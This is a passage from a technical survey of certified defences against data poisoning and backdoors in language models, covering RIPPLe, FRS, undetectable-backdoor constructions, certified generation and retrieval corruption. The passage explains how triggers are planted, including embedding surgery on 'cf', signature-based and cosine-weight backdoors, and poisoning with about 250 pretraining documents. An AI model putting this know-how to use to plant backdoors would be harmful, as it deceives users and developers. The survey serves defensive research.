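Rose and Oprea tested the method on images, with 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. On a version of MNIST with only ones and sevens, it certified more than 45% of test images against a clean-label backdoor with 2% of the training images poisoned. RAB's certified accuracy was already trivial with 0.5% poisoned. The method also reproduces BagFlip's certificates exactly, and it needs less computation when the attacker can change only a few features.

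Limiting the size of each change helps only if the changes are small compared with the noise. On MNIST, raising the permitted change from 1 to 2 made the certificate almost as weak as one that allows any change. Label noise improved on plain bagging only in tasks with two labels. Each example has one label, so changing it removes more information than altering a few pixels.

Neither 2026 framework has been tried on text, but the same calculation works with word deletion as the noise. Suppose a clean-label attacker inserts "cf" into 1% of the training reviews, and the defender deletes 90% of the words from both the training reviews and the test review. If each model draws 100 reviews, the noise removes every copy of "cf" with probability

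0.9 × (1 - 0.1 × 0.01)^100 = 0.81.

The vote can therefore shift by at most 0.19, so a lead of 0.38 would be enough for a certificate. Without deletion in the training reviews, the shift could be as large as 0.67, and no certificate would be possible. The attacker could defeat the version with deletion by also flipping labels, because deleting words from a review doesn't correct its false label.

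This certificate would cover a realistic amount of poison, but the models might learn too little to reach the required lead. In HSOL, 100 texts would leave each model with about 140 words to learn from.

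## Certifying a model built on pretrained weights that may be poisoned

A classifier fine-tuned on clean texts can still contain a backdoor if an attacker poisoned the pretrained weights before the defender downloaded them.

Let W be the clean pretrained weights, W' the poisoned ones, and F(W, D, x) the label that x receives after fine-tuning on D. The defender wants to prove that

F(W', D, x') = F(W, D, x).

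The fine-tuning data D is the same on both sides. The defender has W' but not W, and has never seen the pretraining data.

### A backdoor that survives fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes the weights, so it could erase a backdoor by accident. Kurita and colleagues designed an attack called RIPPLe to prevent this. To a first approximation, one fine-tuning step with learning rate η changes the backdoor's loss by

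-η × (gradient of the backdoor loss · gradient of the fine-tuning loss).

When this inner product is negative, the two goals push the weights in opposing directions and the backdoor weakens. RIPPLe penalizes negative inner products while poisoning the weights, which steers the backdoor towards weights that fine-tuning will not change.

The strongest version adds a step called embedding surgery. The attacker averages the vectors of ten positive words, such as "great" and "amazing", and assigns the result to "cf". Clean reviews almost never contain "cf", so fine-tuning barely changes its vector.

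On SST-2, adding one trigger word made the poisoned model label every negative sentence positive, while a clean model mislabeled 4.2% of them. The attacker does not need the victim's data. With IMDB reviews as a substitute, RIPPLe still flipped 99.8% of the negative sentences, while ordinary training on poisoned examples flipped 14.5%. Company names such as "Nvidia" also worked as triggers, and a review may contain one without anyone inserting it.

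When the victim raised the learning rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005, the success rate of the strongest version of the attack fell from 100% to 65%, and clean accuracy fell by about two percentage points. A defender can also add each vocabulary word to a sample of texts and look for rare words that flip many labels. This exposes the trigger "cf", but it may miss a trigger made of several words.

### Certificates for the fine-tuning data

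Splitting the fine-tuning data does not limit this attack, because every classifier starts from W' and may have the same backdoor. Adding noise to the data does not help either, because the noise would have to mask a difference in the weights.

A defender could instead split by source and fine-tune seven models from seven developers. One poisoned download would corrupt one vote, and a vote of six to one would withstand two. A trigger in the input would still reach every model, so each vote would also need a test-time certificate, as in PECAN. The sources would have to be independent too, which is hard to establish when developers build on one another's models.

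A test-time certificate for the finished classifier can still prove that F(W', D, x') = F(W', D, x). The remaining task is to show that the poisoned and clean weights give the original review the same label.

### Noise on the weights and a search for the trigger

He, Yin and colleagues designed Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing (FRS) for this setting, in *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing*. It works in four steps:

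1. During fine-tuning, the defender limits the size of the weights and adds Gaussian noise to the ten layers nearest the output after each update.
2. After fine-tuning, the defender makes 20 copies of the model with fresh noise in those layers and keeps them for all later texts.
3. For each text, a tree search looks for suspicious passages. It divides the text into shorter and shorter passages, tries random edits and scores each passage by how much the edits change the model's predicted probabilities.
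4. The defender randomly edits the text, with a higher probability inside the suspicious passages, and the 20 copies vote.

The table compares FRS with TextGuard. LWP and BadPre are two other attacks on pretrained weights. BadPre assumes no knowledge of the victim's task.

| Model and attack, SST-2 | Attack success rate, TextGuard → FRS | Accuracy on clean texts, TextGuard → FRS |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, RIPPLe | 52.6% → 45.1% | 75.0% → 82.4% |
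| BERT-base, LWP | 47.8% → 34.3% | 76.1% → 85.7% |
| BERT-base, BadPre | 33.6% → 18.6% | 85.6% → 91.6% |
| LLaMA3-8B, RIPPLe | 30.0% → 26.8% | 86.7% → 89.8% |

Both main parts of FRS contributed to its defense. RIPPLe's success rate against BERT rose from 45.1% to 51.1% without the noise on the weights, and to 48.7% without the search. FRS's reported average certified radius on SST-2 was also larger than TextGuard's, at 34.9% of a text's tokens compared with 27.5%.

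### What the theorem takes for granted

The FRS theorem assumes that the smoothed model built on poisoned weights agrees with a clean model on clean text. But the defender needs to prove this agreement between W' and W. Because the theorem assumes it, the result is only a test-time certificate.

He et al. argue that the assumption approximately holds if the learning rate is small enough. But a small learning rate keeps the weights close to their poisoned starting point, and Kurita et al. found that a higher learning rate weakened the backdoor.

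An appendix argues that adding noise to the weights has about the same effect as fine-tuning on noisy data. It shows only that the average updates are similar, but a certificate depends on the distribution of votes. Both procedures also start from the possibly poisoned weights W', so even if their results matched perfectly, that would not show what would have happened with clean weights.

In principle, noise on the weights could support a real proof, but only for tiny changes. The final copies have noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. With a vote share of at least 0.861, that noise alone could cover a Euclidean distance of about 0.011 between the clean and poisoned weights. Ten layers of BERT-base contain roughly 70 million weights, so the attacker could change each by only about 0.000001 on average. A single fine-tuning step at the usual learning rate can move a weight more than ten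 times as far. The noise also isn't applied to the word vectors, which embedding surgery changes.

### Twenty votes and seven tokens

The theorem also assumes that the search has found the trigger. If the trigger has n tokens and each is randomized with probability ω, all of them are randomized in a share ω^n of the copies. The certificate then holds if

p - (1 - ω^n) > 0.5,

where p is the lower bound on the leading label's vote share. With 20 copies, even a unanimous vote gives a lower bound of only 0.861 at 95% confidence. The table shows how many tokens the formula covers.

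| Votes out of 20 | Lower bound | Tokens at ω = 0.80 | Tokens at ω = 0.94 | Tokens at ω = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.861 | 2 | 7 | 44 |
| 19 | 0.784 | 1 | 5 | 33 |
| 18 | 0.717 | 1 | 3 | 24 |

A radius of 34.9% is about seven tokens in a 20-token sentence. This radius requires a unanimous vote and a randomization probability of about 0.94, a setting that He and colleagues do not report. At 0.99, the formula gives a radius of more tokens than the sentence contains, a guarantee that no useful sentiment classifier could meet.

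The formula gives such large radii because it applies the high probability ω to the trigger wherever it is. The method itself uses ω only inside the suspicious passages, so a trigger word outside them is likely to survive. He and colleagues show three examples in which the search finds an inserted word, but a certificate needs a bound on how often the search fails, including when an attacker designs the trigger to evade it.

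Randomizing a token may not remove it. FRS chooses among insertion, deletion, substitution and swapping neighbours. Inserting a word beside the trigger "cf" or swapping "cf" with its neighbour leaves it in the text, and Kurita and colleagues found that the trigger's position hardly matters. If the four operations are equally likely, "cf" survives at least half the time, so the formula can't certify even one token.

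The search also breaks the usual smoothing argument, which requires the clean and triggered texts to produce the same noisy copies once the trigger is gone. The search may concentrate the edits on "cf" in the triggered review but on "dull" in the original, where changing "dull" affects the prediction most. The rest of the review then receives different noise in the two cases, even in copies where "cf" is gone. A valid proof would also have to bound this difference.

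### Comparing the radii with the attacks

A radius of a third of the text should easily cover RIPPLe's single trigger word, yet the reported attack success rate is 45.1%. This is partly because of how He and colleagues count successes. On SST-2, 73.3% of triggered texts received their correct label and 45.1% received the attacker's label. These add up to 118%, so the attacker's label must have been the correct one for some texts. Assuming both figures describe the same texts, the attack changed at most a third of the labels it needed to change.

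Even after this correction, the reported certified accuracy, which should be a lower bound, is higher than the accuracy under RIPPLe on all three datasets.

| Dataset | Certified accuracy with 10% of tokens changed | Accuracy under RIPPLe |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| OffensEval, offensive language | 81.2% | 79.4% |
| AG's News | 74.7% | 72.4% |

One trigger word is more than 10% of any sentence with fewer than ten words, which could explain part of the gap on SST-2. But certified accuracy on SST-2 is still 73.6% with 20% of tokens changed, and that limit allows one changed word in any sentence of at least five words. If the certified figures come from a model with different poisoned weights, they do not apply to RIPPLe.

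Two of the paper's results also contradict each other. The largest certified radius on SST-2 is 48.6%, so certified accuracy with 50% of tokens changed should be zero, but the reported accuracy is 53.8%.

The radii of FRS and TextGuard are also hard to compare, because FRS's radius measures the share of tokens changed in one text, while TextGuard's measures the number of distinct trigger words across the whole dataset. TextGuard's certificate doesn't cover poisoned weights either. FRS may still be the better practical defence, but its radii are not certificates, and the evidence for it is experimental.

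### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that, for some models, a defender cannot find a backdoor by inspecting the downloaded model. In their setting, the attacker trains the model and keeps a secret key, which lets the attacker slightly change any input so that it receives a different label. Their results depend on whether the defender can only query the model or can also read its weights.

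The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The attacker adds a component that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, this component chooses the label. An auditor who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find an input on which it misbehaves. Someone who reads the weights may notice the added component, but still can't activate it.

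This backdoor can also survive further training. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add one layer to any network so that its outputs stay the same and every gradient is zero. Ordinary fine-tuning then doesn't change the weights.

The second construction hides the backdoor even from an auditor who has the weights and the training data. It uses a network with one hidden layer, in which each unit computes cos(2π(g · x + b)), where g is a list of random weights and b is a random shift. Training sets only the output weights, which combine the hidden units' values into a score whose sign determines the label.

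The attacker chooses a secret vector k and draws each g so that g · k is very close to half an odd number, such as 3.5 or 7.5. Adding k to the input shifts every cosine by an odd number of half turns, and

cos(θ + π × odd number) = -cos θ.

Every hidden unit changes sign, so the score and the label do too. The attacker leaves the training algorithm and data unchanged and tampers only with the random numbers.

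These results rest on assumptions about which problems are hard. The signature construction needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The second construction assumes that an auditor can't tell the attacker's weights from ordinary random ones. An auditor who could would also be able to solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Much of the encryption designed to resist quantum computers is based on lattices. A similar construction for ReLU networks assumes that it is hard to find a hidden group of mutually connected points in a random graph.

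Nobody has proved these assumptions, and proving that one-way functions exist would settle whether P equals NP. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa based a new construction on the lattice assumption in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (July 2026), and Kaneko still treated a closely related problem as hard in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (October 2026). The theorems exclude only tests that run in polynomial time. They would still hold if someone found a faster attack on the assumptions that took more than polynomial time, although the attacker planting the backdoor might need larger keys.

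### How close this is to language models

The 2022 construction that hides a backdoor from an auditor with full access covers only networks with one hidden layer. Bogdanov and colleagues later extended the idea to deep networks whose first layer is random and frozen. Their backdoored models are statistically close to clean ones, so even an auditor with unlimited computing power has little chance of telling them apart. Unlike the key in the 2022 construction, theirs is used to find inputs that are far apart but produce almost the same output.

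In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026) hide a backdoor in pretrained image classifiers, including Transformers, by adding a faint signal to the final layers and covering it with noise. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded more than 93% of the time. Their proof of undetectability compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has had similar noise added, so it does not apply to an auditor who can compare the backdoored weights with the originals.

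For language models, the theory is further from practice. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes an earlier backdoor for Transformers that no efficient auditor can activate, even with access to the weights, although its presence is not fully hidden. Another approach uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide its inner workings. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this approach is far from practical and that even models without a backdoor must contain scrambled circuits.

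An attacker who controls only the labels of training data is more limited. Kaneko proved that if training on labelled examples can teach a model to recognize the trigger, then a defender with as many labelled examples can learn to recognize it too. In one experiment, the trigger was a list of 16 numbers that satisfied a rule. When the rule depended on the number at one secret position, the attacker's four language models recognized new triggers with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's reached 85–93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum, both sides did no better than guessing. The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, and an attacker who supplies the weights can use methods other than training on labels.

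### The consequences for certificates

Undetectable backdoors limit certificates as well as tests. In a model with one of the 2022 backdoors, every input has a nearby input with a different label, so no sound method can certify any input at that radius. If an efficient sound method often succeeded on honest models, an auditor could use it to detect the backdoor. Such a method must therefore also fail on almost all honest models of the same kind, even if they are robust.

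The backdoor in the one-layer network with random weights is a minor obstacle to certification. Bogdanov and colleagues report that anyone can efficiently find input changes at least as damaging as the attacker's, without the key. Since nobody can efficiently distinguish the backdoored network from a clean one, the same search must work on clean networks, and certification should fail for them too. The signature construction is a more serious obstacle because it applies to any classifier, including a robust one. No method that only queries a model can certify it at a radius large enough for an attacker to embed a signature.

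Randomized smoothing avoids this limit because it certifies the vote, not the original model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove, without assumptions about the model, that averaging its outputs over noisy inputs protects against any backdoor triggered by input changes that are small compared with the noise. But an attacker who knows the noise level can plant a backdoor that uses larger changes.

Embedding a signature in text would change many words. A word from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries about 15.6 bits, so a 256-bit signature takes at least 17 words. That is more than the median certified radii reported for word deletion. Deleting 90% of the words would still almost always break a simple signature, but the attacker could use error-correcting codes, which lengthen the signature so that it stays valid after some words are deleted.

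Smoothing also cannot show that the label it protects is correct. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) note in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* that an attacker can choose one input and corrupt the labels of everything around it. A spammer could do this for one planned message and all its close variants. The vote would be stable but wrong, and average accuracy would not visibly change. This is a direct counterexample to the assumption behind FRS.

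### Removing a backdoor without finding it

The 2024 paper also shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the defender picks a random number u and calculates (x + u) + (y - u) with three calls to the program. Each call has a random input, so an attacker can't target a particular sum. All three calls succeed at least 55% of the time, and a majority vote over many repetitions gives the right answer.

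The same approach works for a model if the correct answers follow a simple enough pattern. Suppose they lie on the line 2x + 1, and the model is accurate almost everywhere but returns 100 at x = 0. The defender queries it at 3 and 5, gets 7 and 11, and extends the line back to get 1 at x = 0. With many input features, the defender draws random pairs of points, each pair on a line through the input being checked, estimates the answer from each pair, and takes the median. An attacker can spoil most of these estimates only by making the model inaccurate on many ordinary inputs, which a test on fresh data would reveal.

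This provides the missing comparison between W' and W, because any two sufficiently accurate models lead to nearly the same corrected answer, whether or not one has a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for correct answers that are close to linear or polynomial functions, and for a class that includes shallow decision trees. They need to know how the inputs are distributed, and in the basic linear method any error in the model grows in proportion to the number of features.

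Film reviews do not meet these conditions. No known rule recovers the sentiment of one review from a model's answers to unrelated random reviews. Smoothing cannot replace such a rule because the randomly altered copies it uses stay close to the text the attacker chose.

The other option is to verify the pretraining itself. The 2022 paper suggests that a developer could prove mathematically that it ran the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the source of the random numbers, since tampering with them is enough to plant the second backdoor. The proof would take considerably more computation to produce than the training run, and would not rule out poison already in the agreed data.

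## Certifying generated text against poisoned training data

A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time instead of choosing from a short list of labels. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the voting certificates for classifiers do not work here. A certificate for the tenth token holds only if the first nine stay the same. If poisoned data changes the second token, the certificates for all later tokens no longer apply.

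Treating each complete answer as one label doesn't solve the problem. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible answers of 100 tokens. Models trained on different data rarely agree word for word, so no answer gets a large enough lead to certify.

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker adapt the partition vote to text generation. They fine-tune each model on a separate part of the data, and the models vote on every token.

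### Stability and validity

Ghitu and Wicker define two guarantees for a given prompt. An answer is stable against k poisoned examples if no attack of that size can change any of its tokens. It is valid if no attack of that size can make the model produce a particular harmful token or phrase.

Stability is useful when every detail of an answer matters, as in a lab procedure where 2.3 grams must not become 2.2, but it is stricter than most answers need. Suppose a user asks how to clean a kitchen counter, and the clean model begins "You should clean the surface". If poisoning changes "You" to "To", the answer is no longer stable, but the change is harmless. An answer that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia would be dangerous. Validity rules out that phrase while allowing other changes in wording.

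### Moving votes to the harmful token

Targeted Partition Aggregation certifies validity by calculating how many models an attacker must corrupt before a harmful token wins the vote.

Suppose 100 models vote on the token after "mix bleach with", and "water" gets 45 votes, "warm" 45 and "ammonia" 10. The stability certificate is zero because one corrupted model can break the tie between "water" and "warm". To make "ammonia" win, however, the attacker must take votes from both. After 23 changed votes, "ammonia" has at most 33 and the other two share at least 67, so one of them has at least 34. A 24th changed vote can give "ammonia" 34 and leave the others with 33 each. The certificate against "ammonia" therefore covers 23 poisoned examples.

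If the leading tokens are not tied, the attacker's most efficient strategy is to take votes from the first until it ties with the second, then from both until they tie with the third, and so on until the harmful token is ahead.

The formula in the paper returns 34 for this example, the final vote count for "ammonia". But ten models chose "ammonia" from the start, so the attacker needs to change only 24 votes. If the experiments used the formula as printed, their validity results are too high wherever some models already chose the harmful token.

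### From one token to a conversation

To certify the stability of a longer passage, the defender certifies each token in turn and takes the smallest result. If the attack is too small to change the first token, the certificate for the second token still applies, and so on to the end of the passage.

For each token in a harmful phrase, the defender gives the models the prompt and the preceding tokens of the phrase, and the models vote on the next token. Ghitu and Wicker again take the smallest per-token result. This is sound but too cautious, because the attacker has to produce every token in the phrase, including the hardest. If the three tokens of a phrase need 5, 24 and 8 corrupted models, the smallest result certifies the phrase against only four poisoned examples, although no attack with fewer than 24 can produce the whole phrase.

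Voting on every token is slow, since all the models must finish one token before any can start the next. The models can instead generate several tokens independently and vote on whole phrases. In tests with five-token phrases, this gave similar validity results with a fifth of the computation. Longer phrases split the votes more, because models may express the same meaning in different words. Later phrases were easier to certify than early ones, partly because the models gave stock refusals. Ghitu and Wicker found that this effect grows as each model gets less training data, so a larger radius can indicate a less useful model.

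A third extension certifies many prompts together, as TextGuard does for a test set, because the same corrupted models have to produce the harmful output for every prompt. An optimization program searches for the set of models whose corruption would make the attack succeed on the most prompts. Ghitu and Wicker intend this for conversations, where a user may ask "Are you sure?" and the attack has to succeed in the second answer too.

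### Certified tool calls

The largest experiment tested an AI agent that chooses which external tool to call. Ghitu and Wicker split 50,000 training examples covering 150 tools into 500 parts of 100 examples each. They fine-tuned a separate copy of OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, on each part by training small add-on matrices in every layer.

For the median test prompt, an attacker would need at least 249 changes to the training set, or 0.5% of it, to cause a different valid tool call. The maximum for 500 models is about 250, so the models were nearly unanimous. As in other partition votes, an altered example counts as two changes, so the certificate covers only about half as many altered examples.

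The ensemble chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker report accuracy and radius separately, so it is unclear how many calls were both correct and certified. The test also counted every other valid tool call as harmful. This makes validity almost the same as stability, so the result provides little evidence about the advantage of naming a specific harmful output.

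### Certified preference training

The second set of experiments used preference training, in which a model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the better one. The data came from Anthropic's collection of helpful and harmless answers, split into 20 parts. Even a unanimous vote of 20 models can withstand at most nine poisoned examples.

The table's stability results use a run-off between the top two tokens. Its validity results show how often the certificate rules out the first token of an unsafe answer from the dataset.

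| Model | Stable tokens, 1 poisoned example | Stable tokens, 9 poisoned examples | Validity at 9, each prompt separately | Validity at 9, 100 prompts together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 8.1 | 0.8 | 54.8% | 99.0% |
| Gemma2-2B | 8.3 | 0.8 | 26.2% | 95.5% |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 8.0 | 1.3 | 38.6% | 92.6% |

On average, the first eight tokens were stable against one poisoned example, but only about one token was stable against nine. Validity is above 90% at nine poisoned examples only when the prompts are certified together.

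Those joint figures appear to be too high. If corrupting some set of nine models defeats a prompt, then at least 14% of all possible sets of nine defeat it. The hardest case for the attacker is when 17 models vote for one safe token, three vote for others and none vote for the harmful one. Some single set must therefore defeat at least 14% of the vulnerable prompts. For Gemma2-2B, 73.8% of prompts are vulnerable when certified separately, so more than 10% of all prompts must be vulnerable to the same attack. Joint validity can be at most about 89%, but the reported figure is 95.5%. The limits for OLMo-1B and Qwen1.5-4B are about 93% and 91%, also below the reported figures.

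This calculation assumes that both columns describe the same kind of prompts. One possible explanation is an error in the optimization program. As printed, the program lets the attacker corrupt only models that already vote for the harmful token, but the proof describes the opposite.

Ghitu and Wicker's experiments can't establish their conclusion that supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, is much more secure than preference training. The supervised models chose among 150 tools and voted in an ensemble of 500, while the preference-trained models wrote free text and voted in an ensemble of 20. Either difference could account for the supervised models' larger radii.

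### A test against a real backdoor

Ghitu and Wicker also attacked the 20-model ensemble, using a method from *PoisonBench* (2024), a benchmark for poisoned preference data. They changed the preferred answer in about 10% of the preference pairs to mention a target such as Tesla or Trump. The trigger was the question "What do you think?" at the end of a prompt. They measured attack success as the increase in mentions of the target compared with a model trained on clean data.

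The strongest attacks succeeded 40–49% of the time against a single model and less than 6% of the time against the ensemble. The certificate does not explain this difference, because it covers at most nine poisoned examples and these attacks almost certainly put poison in all 20 parts of the training data. The vote may have helped by removing words that most models would not choose at the same point in a sentence. Each model in the ensemble also trained for only 250 steps, versus 5,000 for the single model, and may not have learned the trigger as well. Testing a single model trained for 250 steps would have helped separate these explanations.

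### The cost of an answer from 500 models

Training the 500 tool-calling models took less than two hours on one graphics processor, but each tool call then took 150 seconds on one processor, compared with 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running all the models in parallel would bring the time back to 0.3 seconds but would need far more hardware.

Fine-tuning only the last three of each model's 16 layers made the ensemble up to 5.9 times as fast, since all the models share the first 13. Accuracy fell from 67% to 54%, and the median radius from 249 to 163.

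In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate model on each supplier's data and combine the models to generate new answers to the training prompts. They then train a fresh copy of the base model on those answers, so only one model has to run after training. In one version, the combined score for each possible next token is the lowest probability that any of the models gives it, so one supplier cannot promote a token on its own. In tests, the new model kept behaviour that the suppliers' data had in common and suppressed behaviour that came from only one supplier.

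This method has no certificate. A voting certificate would carry over to the new model only if the attacker could not change the prompts and every answer used to train the model were certified. But the method does address malicious suppliers, which certificates based on counting examples handle poorly. A malicious supplier can corrupt every example it provides, possibly thousands, and random partitioning spreads them over all the models. Keeping each supplier's data together confines the damage to one model.

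### What the certificate leaves out

Like other certificates that cover only training, a certificate of stability at a prompt containing a trigger guarantees only that the model gives the answer a clean model would give to that prompt. Ghitu and Wicker list triggered backdoors among the threats that their method does not eliminate. The certificate also depends on the shared pretrained weights being clean.

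Another weakness of validity is that someone has to list the harmful phrases in advance. A certificate against "mix bleach with ammonia" doesn't cover "combine ammonia and bleach". The certificate also assumes the phrase comes at the start of the answer. If the answer opens with "Sure, here is a tip" instead, the models are voting on a different text and the defender needs a new certificate. Listing every wording and every possible opening would bring back the enormous number of outputs that validity was meant to avoid.

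### Poison in the retrieved documents

Many chatbots look up documents before answering, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker can mislead these chatbots by planting false information in a web page, without changing the training data. Certificates for this attack assume a limit on how many of the retrieved documents are corrupted.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presented the first of these certificates, for a defence called RobustRAG. The model answers the question separately for each retrieved passage, so a malicious passage can corrupt only one answer. For multiple-choice questions, the system then takes a majority vote. If an attacker inserts one of ten retrieved passages, an answer that leads by at least two votes among the nine clean passages is certain to win, because the malicious passage can add only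 one vote for a rival.

Free-text answers need another way to combine the results, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG counts keywords, at most once per answer, and has the model write a final answer from the most frequent ones. Suppose the system keeps keywords that occur in at least two of the ten answers. A word in two or more clean answers always stays, while a word in only one stays only if the attacker repeats it. A word that occurs in no clean answer, such as "Fuji", is never kept. The attacker can therefore produce only a limited number of keyword combinations, and Xiang and colleagues certify the answer by running the model on all of them and scoring the worst result.

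The other version adds up the next-token probabilities from all the passages. One malicious passage can raise a token's total by at most 1, so it cannot displace a token that leads by more than 1. For long answers, when the lead is too small, the system uses the token the model would choose without any passages. The certificate covers every sequence of tokens the attacker could cause, and it allows the answer to change as long as every possible version is good enough.

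This avoids the need for a list of harmful phrases, but it requires a correct reference answer and the clean passages. The certificate therefore measures how well the system does on a benchmark, and a user can't use it to check whether a particular answer is safe.

With one of ten passages corrupted, the keyword version running on Mistral-7B had a certified accuracy of 38% on 100 short-answer questions about current events, compared with 71% accuracy without an attack. On multiple-choice questions, certified accuracy was 71%, compared with 81% accuracy without an attack. Answers took 1.2 to 3.7 times as long as without the defence. Certified accuracy falls to zero when half the passages are corrupt.

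Later methods try to remove malicious documents or limit their influence before the model writes its answer, and their guarantees concern the documents, not the answer. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) has the model answer from each document separately and uses a second model to detect contradictions between the answers. It then keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, favouring higher-ranked documents in a tie. If at most a fifth of the documents are corrupt and the detector's error rates are low enough, the chance of keeping a malicious document shrinks rapidly as the number of documents grows.

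For ten documents, two of them malicious, the theorem requires the detector to report a false contradiction between clean answers less than 6.25% of the time. The paper's detector is about 91% accurate on an ordinary benchmark and 70% accurate on one designed to be difficult. Benchmark accuracy is a slightly different measure from the rate of false contradictions, but these figures suggest that the requirement is hard to meet. An attacker who learns to fool the detector can push its error rates above what the theorem assumes, so the theorem is weaker than a guarantee against every possible document.

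*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) converts the documents into vectors and chooses a small group that is close to the majority of other groups. It proves a limit on how far corrupt documents can move the resulting average vector. No theorem connects that distance to the answer, so a small movement could still change the answer from "Everest" to "Fuji".

Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *RAGSentinel*, also use vectors, but to find and remove outliers. They prove that their filter keeps only clean documents if most documents are clean and the malicious ones are far enough away. With one malicious document among ten, the theorem's conditions require it to be more than 11 times as far from the overall average as any two clean documents are from each other. The distance is this large partly because the method first subtracts the average of all the vectors, which makes the average of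 the nine clean vectors equal to minus one-ninth of the malicious vector. The defender can't check whether the requirement is met without knowing which document is malicious.

The filter still performed well against actual attacks. On HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several documents, the PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 6–11% of the time against RAGSentinel and 23–34% against RobustRAG, which reads each passage separately. RAGSentinel took about one second per question, and RobustRAG took about three. But on MS-MARCO, a set of web search questions, RobustRAG was more accurate under the same attack with two of the three language models Quan and colleagues tested.

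## What a guarantee at the scale of large language models would require

The certificates for generated text cover fine-tuning on at most 50,000 examples. Before fine-tuning, a large language model is pretrained to predict the next token in documents collected mostly from the public web. Anyone can publish there, and no developer can read billions of documents. How hard pretraining is to certify depends mainly on how many of those documents an attacker has to poison.

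### About 250 documents

In earlier experiments, the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the pretraining data, such as 0.1%. Large models look safe under that assumption because 0.1% of 260 billion tokens is more text than most attackers could plant.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption by pretraining 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The standard runs used about 20 tokens per parameter, the "Chinchilla-optimal" ratio, which makes good use of a fixed amount of computation. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double that amount of data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and ran every combination with three random seeds.

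Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever its input contained the trigger. It counted as a success if perplexity, which is higher for less predictable text, rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size.

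The largest model, with 13 billion parameters, trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with 600 million, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor either one. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens and 0.0035% of the smallest model's.

The pattern also held for a backdoor that switched a model's output from English to German, and for fine-tuning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack.

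Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a partial explanation based on a single artificial neuron whose behaviour they can calculate exactly. If the neuron's features are fixed, cutting the poisoned fraction by a factor of 10,000 requires a trigger 100 times stronger. If the neuron learns its features from the data, as modern networks do, the trigger has to be only ten times stronger. Because dilution still requires a stronger trigger, the model does not fully explain why a constant number of poisoned documents can be enough.

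### Follow-up experiments

Later experiments suggest that 250 poisoned documents are not always enough. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tried to plant a more complex behaviour in AI agents and tested for it after further training on clean data. None of their five runs with 250 poisoned documents produced a working backdoor, although larger amounts of poisoned data did. Souly and colleagues had not tested whether their backdoors would survive such training.

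Researchers also disagree about the effect of model size. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more vulnerable when the fraction of poisoned data stayed the same. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that larger models kept less of the poison's effect after instruction tuning on clean data. The two teams measured different behaviours, and their largest models had 4 billion and 1.3 billion parameters, so neither result settles what would happen in a much larger model. Graf and colleagues also estimate that an attacker could realistically get 250 documents into a web-scraped corpus.

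In fine-tuning, both the number of poisoned examples and their dilution can affect whether a model learns the poisoned behaviour. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer one user in German. With 100,000 clean examples, the behaviour appeared with 500 poisoned examples but not with 400. With 1,500 poisoned examples, it appeared at some point in every run, even among 400,000 clean examples. Adding clean data sometimes made the behaviour stronger.

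A useful certificate therefore has to cover at least a few hundred planted documents, and probably more. In one set of experiments, 250 were enough to break an undefended model, but an attacker could plant 1,000, which a certificate for 250 would not cover.

### Counting documents instead of percentages

As with text classifiers, a larger corpus helps a partition vote if the attacker can plant only a fixed number of documents, but not if the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the corpus. The results of Souly and colleagues therefore favour certificates stated as a number of documents.

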